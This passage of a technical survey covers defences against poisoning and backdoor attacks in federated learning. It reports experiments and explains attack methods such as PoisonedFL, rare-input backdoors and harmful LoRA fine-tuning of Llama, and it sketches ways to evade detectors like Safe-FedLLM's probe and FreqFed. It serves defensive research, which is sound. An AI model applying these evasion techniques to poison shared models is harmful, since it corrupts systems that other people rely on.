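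Subramanian and colleagues also tested the defence without client history, and found that history can help both to catch malicious updates and to avoid rejecting honest clients. Against an attack that aligns its updates with honest ones layer by layer, the full defence caught 99.7% of malicious updates. Without any history, it caught 67.5%, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 1.2% to 5.7%. Against an attack in which several clients each plant one piece of the trigger, removing the historical score did not change detection, but wrongful rejections of honest clients rose from none to 9.1%.

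Over the six attacks, FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates. Five groups of client data accounted for a third of these errors, and the server rejected updates from the clients holding that data 69% of the time.

Subramanian and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, called CovertLayers. It concentrates the backdoor in the layers that matter most to it, adds noise to the others to hide this, and brings the update's length and direction closer to those of honest updates. The attacker practises on its own models and doesn't see the server's record. FedMAST rejected every malicious update, while FLAME, a defence that clusters updates, limits their length and adds noise, accepted 41% of them. Assuming that the attacker can't see the record is more realistic for FedMAST than for SpectralKrum, because the global model reveals past aggregates but not the features of individual clients.

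*GShield* (2025) also learns its reference during training. It clusters clients by the similarity of their gradients, fits a bell curve to the similarity scores of the clients it classes as honest, and checks later updates against that curve. It needs no clean data or advance knowledge of the attackers, so its reliability depends on whether the first clusters it accepts as honest really are.

### Training a detector on examples of attacks

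A server that knows what kind of attack to expect can train on examples of it. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, do this for language models that clients fine-tune with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. Before federated training starts, the server collects updates from harmless and harmful training data and fits a logistic regression to tell them apart. The resulting probe takes the changes x in the first layer's added matrices and returns

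s = σ(aᵀx + c),

where a and c are the fitted weights and σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The server gives less weight to clients with a high s, and skips the round if nearly all of them look malicious.

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with 30% of the clients training on harmful conversations. After training, they sent the model harmful requests and used pattern matching to count how often it responded safely. The three versions of the defence differ in how they turn the probe's output into weights.

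| Honest clients' data | No malicious clients | Plain average | DnC | Probe, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 90.8% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 84.4% to 91.9% |
| WildChat | 84.8% | 49.4% | 48.7% | 79.4% to 82.1% |

DnC, which uses only the current batch, hardly improved on plain averaging. Having examples of the attack made a large difference here. But the malicious clients ran the normal training software on bad data and did not try to evade the probe. A client that chooses its update directly could train the first layer on harmless text and put the harmful changes in the other layers, which the probe does not examine.

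The probe also becomes less reliable over time, because updates drift away from the examples as the model changes and the learning rate falls. Two of the three versions therefore update the clients' weights only in the early rounds and keep them fixed for the rest of training. A malicious client could behave well until the weights are fixed and then attack at full weight. In the third version, each client also trains a separate copy of the added matrices, which starts from the same fixed point every time and is used only as input to the probe. The copy's updates don't drift, but the client produces them, so an attacker who controls the client can train the copy on harmless data and the real matrices on any data they choose.

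## Honest clients with different data

In most of the calculations so far, honest updates scatter randomly around a common average. Real clients also differ systematically. For example, a phone's owner may type in a second language, or a hospital may treat mostly older patients. Such differences increase the variance among honest updates and, unlike random noise, persist from round to round.

### Two sources of honest variance

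A client usually computes its update from a random batch of its data, so the update is the client's own average gradient plus noise. The covariance of honest updates is therefore the sum of two parts, one from the noise within each client and one from the differences between clients. Larger batches shrink only the first part, as does momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that when clients hold different classes of image, larger batches don't make their gradients any more alike.

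If a fraction p of honest clients have updates whose mean is a distance H from the mean of the rest, the difference adds p(1 − p)H² to the variance along the line between the two means. The formula for malicious clients is the same, with ε in place of p. A small honest group can therefore determine the top direction just as attackers can.

### An honest minority that hides an attack

Suppose that 70 of 100 clients are honest and have ordinary data, 10 are honest and have unusual data, and 20 are malicious. Updates within each honest group have a variance of 1 in every direction. The attackers send the honest average, (1.25, 0), shifted by 6 along the second axis.

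| Clients | Average update | Average outlier score | Number DnC removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 honest, ordinary data | (0, 0) | 2.6 | 10 |
| 10 honest, unusual data | (10, 0) | 77.6 | 10 |
| 20 malicious | (1.25, 6) | 0 | 0 |

The variance is 9.6 along the first axis and 6.6 along the second, so the direction of greatest variance separates the two honest groups. Divide-and-Conquer (DnC) removes all ten unusual clients, then removes ten ordinary ones to reach its quota of 20. Its result is 1.7 away from the honest average, compared with 1.2 for plain averaging. Without the ten unusual clients, the second axis would have the greatest variance and DnC would remove the attackers.

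Repeated filtering does better, but the model loses most of what the unusual clients could contribute. With a threshold of √20, about 4.5 times the variance within each group, the first pass removes about three quarters of the unusual clients' weight and none of the attackers'. The second pass removes the attackers.

The server could avoid excluding unusual clients by raising the threshold. The true honest variance along the first axis is 11.9, so a threshold of √20 times that would be 53. But attackers could then move 18 away along the second axis without triggering the filter, which would raise the bias from 0.96 to 3.6. With a single threshold for all directions, the server must either exclude unusual clients or let attackers introduce more bias.

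### Who bears the cost

An honest client with unusual data is an outlier in every round, whereas random noise might make a different client the outlier each time. FedMAST, for example, repeatedly rejected the clients holding five groups of data. When the server keeps rejecting a phone's updates, the phone still uses battery and bandwidth for training, but its owner gets a model fitted to other people.

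Overall accuracy can hide this harm. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model with 24 honest clients and no attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before it, in both the training and test images, and sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the clients. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%.

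The three most common digits make up about 87.5% of such a test set, so a model could reach those lower figures without recognising any of the other seven. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping, which pulls distant updates closer to a reference point instead of discarding them, matched plain averaging at 98.8%.

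The test did not include a spectral rule, but a simpler example from the same paper shows how one would behave. Suppose 51 honest clients send −1 and 50 send +1. The average is about −0.01, but the median is −1 because it ignores the smaller group. If DnC expects 20 malicious clients, it removes 20 from the smaller group, because their scores are slightly higher, and returns −0.26. This is much closer to the average than the median is, but it is still clearly biased towards a group that is larger by only one client.

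### DnC on handwriting from 3,400 people

FEMNIST is a more realistic test because each of its 3,400 clients holds letters and digits written by a different person, with an average of about 227 images per client. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr drew 60 clients per round and made 20% of clients malicious. DnC reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack.

The table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy by. Resampling is a method for evening out differences between clients before the server applies DnC.

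| Attack | DnC, honest updates known | With resampling | DnC, honest updates unknown | With resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to earlier rules | 48.1 | 79.3 | 12.7 | 77.5 |
| Min-Max | 13.8 | 80.5 | 9.3 | 79.1 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 45.9 | 11.7 | 43.4 |
| Adaptive | 78.6 | 77.6 | 10.2 | 70.6 |

Against attackers who know the honest updates, DnC is one of the worst choices. Min-Sum cuts its accuracy to 7.3%, while the trimmed mean keeps 57.0% under the worst attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried on it. Against attackers without that knowledge, DnC is the best of the rules tested, with 73.9% in the worst case compared with 61.5% for the trimmed mean. (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr name Krum as the best earlier rule, at 66.4%, but their own results show Min-Sum reducing it to 61.3%.)

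They attribute the failures to honest gradients pointing in different directions, which prevents DnC from reliably detecting malicious ones. This doesn't explain why the attackers' knowledge matters so much. It may matter because uninformed attackers have to estimate the honest average from their own clients' data. With 12 malicious clients and honest updates scattered a distance L from their average in unrelated directions, the estimate misses the average of the other 48 by about 0.32L. If all 12 malicious clients copy this error, it adds 0.16 × (0.32L)², or L²/60, to the variance, as much as a single honest update adds along its own direction. The error alone could therefore expose the attackers to DnC before they add any deliberate shift.

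If this is the reason, the 12.7-point loss depends on attackers having poor estimates. They could improve those estimates by collecting more data or by comparing successive global models, which reveals the server's past aggregates.

### Why resampling and bucketing don't suit a spectral rule

Resampling makes s copies of every update, shuffles them into as many groups as there are clients, and passes the group averages to the aggregation rule. Karimireddy and colleagues later replaced it with bucketing, which averages the updates from random groups of s clients without copying them. They found that the two methods converge at almost the same rate, and bucketing leaves the server with fewer vectors to process.

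Averaging s honest updates divides their variance by s, which helps rules based on finding a typical update. In the test without attackers, buckets of two raised accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% with the median and from 82.6% to 97.3% with the geometric median. Krum improved less, from 89.9% to 93.3%.

Bucketing also helped against the mimic attack, in which every malicious client copies one honest client. A defence can't tell the copies from the original, but they give that client's data too much influence. With five of 25 clients malicious and each client holding only some of the digits, the geometric median reached 78.9% accuracy without bucketing and 91.2% with it. Krum's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 53.2%.

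The drawback, as in the bucketed version of filtering, is contamination. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute their poor results to resampling increasing the number of malicious updates the rule processes. A calculation supports this. With 12 of 60 clients malicious and two copies of each update, about 22 of the 60 groups contain at least one malicious copy. If DnC still removes only 12 groups, about ten contaminated ones remain even with a perfect ranking, and malicious updates keep about 10% of the total weight. Without resampling, DnC would remove every malicious update if it ranked them perfectly.

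The server could remove 24 groups instead, but a spectral rule would still have a further problem, because random averaging divides the whole covariance matrix by s, including the part that comes from the attack. The top direction therefore stays the same, and an honest minority that hid the attackers before will still hide them. Malicious groups also become harder to tell apart from honest ones. With s = 2, a single malicious update shifts its group's average by half as much, while the honest standard deviation falls only to 71% of its former size. The gap between malicious and honest groups, measured in honest standard deviations, therefore shrinks by 29%.

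Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) independently tested bucketing in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*. On CIFAR-10, with clients holding different data, bucketing lowered DnC's accuracy under five of six attacks, by up to 6.0 points, and barely changed it under the sixth. It raised Multi-Krum's accuracy under all six.

The direction of these results fits the calculation, but their size doesn't confirm it. Under Min-Max, DnC lost 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 with bucketing and nearly 70 on FEMNIST with resampling. Resampling also reduced the damage from Min-Sum when attackers knew the honest updates, which contamination can't explain. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr don't report how many copies they made or whether they raised the number of groups to remove, and either could account for part of the difference.

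### A limit that no rule can beat

Some of this error is unavoidable. In the earlier example, where 80 clients send 0 and 20 send 2.24, the server can't tell whether the 20 are malicious, even if it knows that exactly 20 clients are. If the 20 send 1 instead and are malicious, the honest average is 0. If the malicious clients are 20 of those that sent 0, the honest average is 20/80 = 0.25, and a server that answers 0 has excluded every honest client with unusual data.

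DnC would make this mistake, since it would remove the 20 clients that sent 1. Attackers may therefore only need to send ordinary updates to exclude an honest minority from training.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, state the general limit. For any rule that knows only the number of malicious clients, there are updates for which

(bias)² ≥ ε/(1 − 2ε) × (average squared distance of honest updates from their mean).

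In the example, the squared bias is 0.0625 and the average squared distance is 0.1875. Their ratio is one third, which matches the formula for ε = 0.2. The upper bounds given earlier for Krum and Multi-Krum are more than ten times this ratio.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar limit for the trained model. They assume that the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average is at most ζ², and give a fraction ε of clients a loss whose gradient differs from everyone else's by ζ/√ε. This shifts the honest average by ζ√ε if those clients are honest, but not if they are malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so whichever model it returns, the honest average gradient at that model has a length of at least ζ√ε/2 in one of them. For ε = 0.2, this lower bound is 0.22ζ.

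This spread comes from the clients' data, so the server can't reduce it by averaging over time, as it could with spread from random batches. The limit therefore holds however long training lasts.

#### When clients agree at the end of training

The limit matters less if a single model can fit everyone's data. Each client's gradient then shrinks to zero as training approaches that model, and so do the differences between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues express this as

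(average squared distance between client gradients) ≤ B² × (squared length of the average gradient),

and prove that training can then reach the exact optimum despite malicious clients, provided B² is below 1/(60cε). The constant c depends on the aggregation rule. For the geometric median with bucketing it is at least 16, so with 20% of clients malicious, B must be below about 0.07. Honest gradients would have to differ from their average by less than about 7% of its length, which is unlikely when clients hold different classes of image.

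A better proof might relax this condition but could not remove it. If the bias can be as long as the average gradient, attackers can cancel the gradient and stop progress. Given the limit from Allouah and colleagues, ruling this out requires ε < 1/(2 + B²). With 20% malicious clients, B² must therefore be below 3, whatever rule the server uses. Karimireddy and colleagues found in experiments that B² fell as they made the network larger, so large models may be easier to protect in this respect.

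*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) allows for both kinds of difference by bounding the squared distance by a constant G², which need not be zero, plus B² times the squared gradient. This covers problems that a fixed limit can't, such as fitting a straight line when each client holds a different point. In that problem, the clients' gradients grow apart without limit as the model moves away from the solution.

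### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose replacing bucketing with a method that uses no random grouping. If f of the n clients are malicious, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies an ordinary robust rule.

In the five-client example, with f = 1, the four updates nearest to each honest update, counting itself, are the honest ones, so all four become (2, 2). The malicious update (−3, −3) becomes the average of itself and three honest updates. This is either (0.75, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.75), depending on which of two equally distant honest updates is included. Mixing removes all the spread among the honest updates and moves the malicious update most of the way towards them.

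Mixing n updates with d parameters each takes about n²d operations. Allouah and colleagues present this as an advantage over spectral methods, but finding the top direction from the updates' inner products takes about as many operations, and a server could compute those products once and use them for both steps.

The mixing experiment used MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious. Most honest clients held examples of only a few of the ten digits. The table gives the lowest accuracy over five attacks, measured on the best model from each training run.

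| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Accuracy without attackers was 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 percentage points. Bucketing did poorly partly because there were few clients. Buckets of two produce only nine averages, and four attackers can contaminate four of them.

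The theory is less impressive than these results. If κ is a rule's worst ratio of squared bias to average squared distance, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes it to at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

With 20% of clients malicious, the bound is 2(κ + 1), which is larger than κ. The bound can show an improvement only when fewer than one client in nine is malicious, and nearly one in four was malicious in the experiments. It is useful for small ε, where it guarantees that the ratio falls in proportion to ε, the best possible order.

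None of these tests combined mixing with a spectral rule. Mixing reduces unrelated differences between clients, which should make a shared malicious shift easier to find, but it may not protect a minority. In the example with ten unusual clients, the 80 nearest neighbours of an ordinary client are the 70 ordinary clients and ten attackers. The mixed updates of all 70 would therefore contain some of the attack and nothing from the unusual clients.

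### Splitting updates into groups of coordinates

Liu and colleagues take a different approach, called GAS, which has four steps:

1. Divide the coordinates at random into p groups.
2. Apply a robust rule, such as DnC, to each group separately to get a reference value.
3. Measure each client's distance from the reference in every group, and add up the distances.
4. Average the full updates of the n − f clients with the lowest totals.

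GAS makes one decision per client, unlike the block filtering that the HiDRA attack defeated, so small shifts in many groups can add up to a high total.

The experiments covered six attacks, with 20% of clients malicious. The lowest accuracies were:

| Data | DnC | GAS with DnC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| FEMNIST | 8.3% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet-12 (photographs) | 5.6% | 63.0% |

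GAS prevented DnC's collapses and made little difference where DnC already worked. On FEMNIST, DnC alone collapsed under Min-Max but kept 74.2% accuracy under Min-Sum. Its accuracy also fell to 8.9% when malicious clients merely reversed their gradients. With informed attackers, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead found that DnC collapsed on this dataset under Min-Sum but not under Min-Max.

GAS still needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious. Under the LIE attack on CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious, GAS with DnC reached 61.9% accuracy when the estimate was correct, 60.5% when it was 30% and 56.9% when it was 10%. With each of the other five base rules, an estimate of 10% gave higher accuracy than one of 30%, so discarding honest clients reduced accuracy more than keeping some malicious ones.

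None of the six attacks was designed to defeat GAS, but its last two steps suggest a way to do so, because they rank clients only by distance and ignore direction. When honest clients have very different data, their updates all lie far from the reference, so attackers can move their own updates almost as far in a shared direction and still rank among the closest. Min-Max and Min-Sum limit distance in a similar way, and they were the two most damaging attacks on GAS with DnC on FEMNIST.

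Ranking by distance doesn't protect unusual honest clients either. In the 100-client example, the attackers are closer to the reference than the ten unusual clients, so GAS would remove all ten unusual clients but only half of the attackers. The resulting error would be about 1.3, which is lower than DnC's 1.7 but slightly higher than that of plain averaging.

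## Backdoors and other attacks with small or slow shifts

Most of the defences so far limit how far attackers can move the aggregate in one round. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assumed that this is enough, reasoning that a malicious update has an impact only if it deviates substantially from the honest ones. Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen stopped a backdoor in BERT, but they excluded attacks that succeed without a large bias. Some backdoors need only a small change to the model, and attackers can also build a large change out of small ones over many rounds.

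### Backdoors on rare inputs

A malicious client can plant a backdoor by running the ordinary training software on images with some wrong labels. Its update may then be close to what an honest client with slightly different images would send. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) made such attacks more durable by mislabelling only images that other clients rarely hold. In one example, the malicious client labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains planes but none of Southwest's, so the backdoor need not affect test accuracy.

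A model with two weights shows why this works. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and labels an image "plane" when the result is positive. Ordinary planes have features (1, 0), Southwest planes have features (1, 2), and the weights start at (1, 0). Lowering w₂ to −0.5 makes the model misclassify every Southwest plane without affecting the others. Honest clients don't undo the change, because x₂ is zero in all their images, which makes their gradient for w₂ zero. An attacker who can lower w₂ by only 0.01 per round needs 50 rounds.

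Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for one layer of a larger network. If small changes to the rare inputs would fool the model, then a small change to the layer's weights can fool it on the unaltered inputs without changing its output on ordinary training examples. The proof needs a layer with at least as many neurons as there are examples, so it doesn't cover most practical networks, but it explains why small weight changes can be enough to fool a model.

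In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server drew 10 of 200 clients per round, and one attacker took part in every tenth round. The attacker had to train on a mixture of rare and ordinary images, because the backdoor was weak with too few rare images or with only rare ones. Training on this mixture produced long updates, which Krum and Multi-Krum usually rejected. In a stronger version, the attacker repeatedly pulled its model back to within a fixed distance of the global model during training. With a well-chosen distance, this version got past Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, a cap on update length and a small amount of added noise. Krum could strengthen the backdoor, because it discards every other update when it selects the malicious one.

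Attacking less often slowed the backdoor but didn't prevent it. The attack weakened when honest clients also had correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, though it remained fairly strong when those clients held half of the Southwest images.

Wang and colleagues did not test a spectral defence, but a lone attacker is hard for one to detect. A shift shows up in the covariance when several malicious updates share it, whereas a single malicious update of ordinary length in a round of ten adds about as much variance as an honest update.

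Rejecting every unusual update would stop the backdoor but would also exclude honest clients with unusual data. When ten honest clients had correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of them, and Multi-Krum selected any only when several appeared in the same round.

### How a small bias adds up

If attackers bias the aggregate by b in the same direction every round, the total bias after T rounds is Tb. Random errors partly cancel, so if their standard deviation is s per round, their total is typically only s√T. The total bias becomes larger than the typical total random error once T exceeds (s/b)².

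In the earlier example with 50 clients and 10,000 coordinates, a shared shift just too small to stand out biased the result of Divide-and-Conquer (DnC) by 1.8σ. The table shows how this bias grows if the server adds each aggregate to the model and honest gradients don't change in response.

| Rounds | Total bias | Random error in the same direction | Random error over all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
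| 1 | 1.8σ | 0.16σ | 16σ |
| 100 | 180σ | 1.6σ | 160σ |
| 1,000 | 1,800σ | 5σ | 500σ |

The bias is a ninth of the total random error in the first round, but exceeds it after about 80 rounds. Even a bias of 0.016σ, a tenth of the random error in its own direction, catches up with that error after 100 rounds.

In practice, honest gradients counter the drift as the loss rises. If the loss has curvature c in the attackers' direction, the model stops at a distance b/c from the optimum, where the honest gradient cancels the bias b. The extra loss there is b²/(2c). The flatter the loss, the farther the model can drift, and in the two-weight example, honest clients' loss is completely flat along w₂.

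Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that many defences can't avoid this kind of error. Their theorem covers any method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names in every round. For each such method, if there are enough clients, there is a training problem on which the expected extra loss is at least of order εσ²/c, however long training lasts. Substituting a bias of σ√ε, the best possible order for a single round, into b²/(2c) gives a loss of the same order.

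The theorem applies to DnC, filtering and RandEigen because they keep no record of earlier rounds. It also applies to SpectralKrum, because SpectralKrum stores past aggregates but not which clients contributed to them.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose momentum as a remedy. If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in a client's running average, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 23% of its former size, while a constant shift stays the same. The shift therefore becomes more than four times as large relative to the noise.

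This works only if the same clients remain malicious. *Learning from History* notes that if the attackers can change every round, the lower bound applies to every method. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows this problem with three clients that use momentum. As the attacker role moves between them, every client's running average absorbs some of the attack, and training drifts towards a worse solution. Momentum also works poorly for phones, because a phone that takes part once in hundreds of rounds has no recent gradients to average.

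### PoisonedFL: one direction for the whole of training

Many attacks become less effective because their updates change direction between rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured these changes for the Fang attack on a model trained with the trimmed mean. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the attack's coordinates changed sign from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Over roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% changed sign, close to the 50% expected from random directions, and the model recovered.

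Their own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps one direction throughout:

1. Choose a plus or minus sign at random for every parameter and never change it.
2. Use the latest change in the global model to estimate how much honest clients change each parameter, and copy those proportions.
3. Make the malicious update c times as long as the last aggregate, starting with c = 8.
4. Check whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If it hasn't, multiply c by 0.7, but never go below 0.5.

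The attacker needs only the global models. The check in step 4 counts how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction. About half would do so by chance. In a model with a million parameters, 50.12% is enough to pass at the 1% significance level, so the attacker can tell even when only a little of the attack is getting through.

The experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server drew a tenth of them each round. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the model got wrong. The "worst earlier attack" is the most damaging of seven, five of which had access to all the honest updates.

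| Data and rule | No attack | Worst earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% |
| MNIST, median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FLTrust | 34.8% | 46.5% | 88.8% |

An error rate of 90% on ten classes is no better than guessing. With 60 fake clients instead of 240, PoisonedFL still defeated six of the eight defences on CIFAR-10. The attack is much better suited to open networks of phones, where someone can simulate extra devices, than to a group of hospitals that know one another.

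None of the eight defences was spectral, and it is unclear how a spectral one would do. A malicious update eight times as long as the last aggregate may still be shorter than an honest update. If honest updates consist mostly of independent noise, the average of 120 is only about an eleventh as long as one of them, so the malicious update would be about 0.7 times the ordinary length. By the earlier formulas, identical updates from a sixth of the clients become the top direction at 0.2 times the ordinary length if the noise is equal in every direction, but at 1.2 times if one direction holds a quarter of the variance, as in the measurements on LeNet. PoisonedFL's updates fall between these two thresholds, and it would also shrink them if the server removed them.

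An attack's consistency between rounds can make it detectable, so Xie and colleagues built a detector that counts how often each client's coordinates change sign from one round to the next. It caught the original attack. They then flipped a random 8% of the signs in each malicious update and made those coordinates tiny, which reduced detection to zero while the attack still ruined the model. A second detector checked for clients with nearly identical updates, but adding noise defeated it.

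### STAR-FL: looking for clients that resemble each other

Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, assume that malicious clients with a common backdoor resemble each other more than honest clients do. The server examines the part of each update that belongs to the network's last layer, where they expect a backdoor to link the trigger to the attacker's label. Each round has four steps:

1. Use principal component analysis to reduce the last-layer updates to two dimensions, then split the clients into two clusters.
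2. Compute the average cosine similarity within each cluster, and suspect the cluster whose members are more alike. Also suspect clients far from the centre of their cluster.
3. Compare each client's update with a running average of its own updates, and suspect the smaller group when the clients separate by how consistent they are.
4. For each parameter, add up the signs of the remaining updates. If the total is more than 3 or 4 in either direction, apply the average change. Otherwise, apply it in reverse.

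The published algorithm keeps only clients that pass both the cluster test and the history test, although the paper's text describes removing only clients that fail both.

In the main tests, 6 of the 20 clients were malicious, and the server selected 10 per round. "Sign vote alone" refers to an earlier defence that uses only step 4.

| Data | Backdoor success, plain average | Sign vote alone | STAR-FL | Accuracy, plain average | Accuracy, STAR-FL |
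|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 48.6% | 3.6% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 43.6% | 4.1% | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 21.0% | 7.0% | 59.3% | 53.6% |

STAR-FL's advantage over the sign vote suggests that the filters matter when 30% of clients are malicious. Tabassum and Wu tested the parts separately only with 10% malicious, so it is unknown which filter matters at 30%. At 10%, either filter or the sign vote was enough on its own to keep the backdoor's success rate below 7%. That setting is also a weak test of the role of resemblance between attackers, because only two of the 20 clients were malicious and the server drew both in only about 24% of rounds.

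The sign vote probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy. If ten honest clients disagree at random about a parameter, the vote total falls within 4 of zero 89% of the time, and the server then reverses the change. With 10% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.0% with the two filters and 74.6% with the vote added.

Differences between clients' data weaken the assumption that malicious updates form the tighter cluster, because malicious clients with dissimilar data also send dissimilar updates. On Fashion-MNIST with 30% of clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate rose to 9.1% when clients' data differed moderately and to 20.1% when the data was more skewed. Two honest clients with the same unusual images could also form the tighter cluster.

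An attacker could break the assumption by making malicious updates less alike than honest ones. Tabassum and Wu tried this by adding random noise to the updates, attacking in every round so each client's history stayed consistent, and using several triggers. The backdoor succeeded 3.4% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 4.3% on CIFAR-10. They don't report how well this attack works without a defence, so these rates may be low because the noise damaged the backdoor itself. They also didn't test an attacker that trains the last layer honestly and puts the backdoor in earlier layers, which the cluster test doesn't cover.

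### FedMAST: tracking one client's singular values

The version of FedMAST described earlier combines three scores from the current and past rounds. It also has a separate spectral score, which Subramanian and colleagues designed for slow attacks. This score uses the singular values of the change a client makes to its own weight matrices, rather than those of a matrix with one row per client.

For each of three groups of layers, the server computes the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, which measures how concentrated the change is in a single direction. It also computes the entropy of the singular values, which is highest when they are equal. Singular values of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 0.67 and an entropy of 0.87, while 2, 2 and 2 give 0.33 and 1.10.

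The server then takes these steps:

1. Express each quantity as a deviation from the typical client in the round, and average over the layers.
2. Subtract the ratio's deviation from the entropy's. A positive result s means that the change is spread more evenly than usual.
3. Update the client's running score D to 0.7D + 0.3s.
4. Once a client has appeared five times, exclude it if D is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of the clients with enough appearances.

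Keeping the sign of s lets random deviations cancel. The running average reduces independent noise to about 42% of its size but leaves a constant deviation unchanged, just as momentum does.

The evidence for the spectral score comes mainly from the layer-aligned attack mentioned earlier, in which three of the ten clients in a round were malicious. The score flagged 89.0% of their updates, while the three other scores each flagged at most 1.8%.

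| Version of FedMAST | Malicious updates caught | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| No spectral score | 29.6% | 24.1% |
| Spectral score without signs or memory | 34.6% | 22.7% |
| Spectral features mixed in with the others | 23.9% | 25.9% |

This is good evidence that memory and signs can expose a shift too small to detect in one round. However, the score flagged none of the malicious updates from 3DFed, an attack that coordinates clients in different roles, though the other scores caught them all. The complete defence also rejected 23% of honest updates under the layer-aligned attack.

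The spectral score flags only changes that are spread unusually evenly, so an attacker could evade it by making its changes more concentrated, or by alternating between even and concentrated changes. If 30 of 100 tracked clients are malicious and have the highest scores, a cutoff at the 85th percentile misses about half of them. An attacker could also abandon each identity after four appearances, before it is scored at the fifth. With 100 clients and ten per round, a client takes about 50 rounds to appear five times. With 80,000 phones and 100 per round, it would take about 4,000 rounds.

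Subramanian and colleagues' adaptive attack, CovertLayers, doesn't target the spectral score. They leave new identities and attacks on that score to future work.

### FreqFed and other frequency transforms

*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of spectrum, computed with the discrete cosine transform. This transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves, where low frequencies describe gradual changes across the grid and high frequencies describe rapid ones. The server applies the transform to the weights each client returns, keeps the low-frequency coefficients and measures the angle between every pair of clients. It then clusters the clients by these angles and averages the weights of the largest group. The method needs an honest majority but no estimate of how many clients are malicious.

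The table shows how often backdoors worked on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious. The figures without an attack aren't all zero because an ordinary model sometimes gives the answer the attacker wants by mistake.

| Backdoor | No attack | Plain average | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Rare inputs, from *Attack of the Tails* | 4.2% | 73.4% | 4.1% |
| Trigger split between clients | 0.4% | 93.8% | 0.4% |

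FreqFed also stopped untargeted attacks when 49% of clients were malicious. Under the strongest attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 77.1% with FreqFed, compared with 10.0% with plain averaging and 68.7% with FLAME, the next-best defence.

The theoretical case for FreqFed is weaker than these results. Fereidooni and colleagues point out that neural networks learn low frequencies first, but that finding concerns how a network's output varies with its input. The frequencies in FreqFed describe how weights vary across a matrix, which depends on the arbitrary order of the neurons. The full transform also preserves the angles between clients' weights, so it can't separate clients any better than the original weights do, and any benefit must come from the choice of coefficients to discard.

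The choice of which coefficients the server keeps is fixed and public. For a square matrix, the server keeps about one in eight, all of them low-frequency. An attacker can copy those coefficients from an honest model and set the rest to anything, and the server will measure no difference between the two models.

Fereidooni and colleagues tried a version of this. After each pass over the data, their attacker replaced the low-frequency coefficients with benign ones and continued training. The backdoor then failed even without a defence, so they concluded that it needs the low frequencies. But the training between replacements could have stored the backdoor in the coefficients that the next replacement erased. An attacker could instead train only the other seven eighths of the coefficients from the start. In the Safe-FedLLM tests, malicious clients made a language model less safe by training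 LoRA matrices, which hold a far smaller share of a model's parameters.

An untargeted attacker wouldn't need to train anything. It could add huge random numbers to the high-frequency coefficients of an honest model, and FreqFed would average them in, because it doesn't limit the length of an update. The published experiments don't include this attack.

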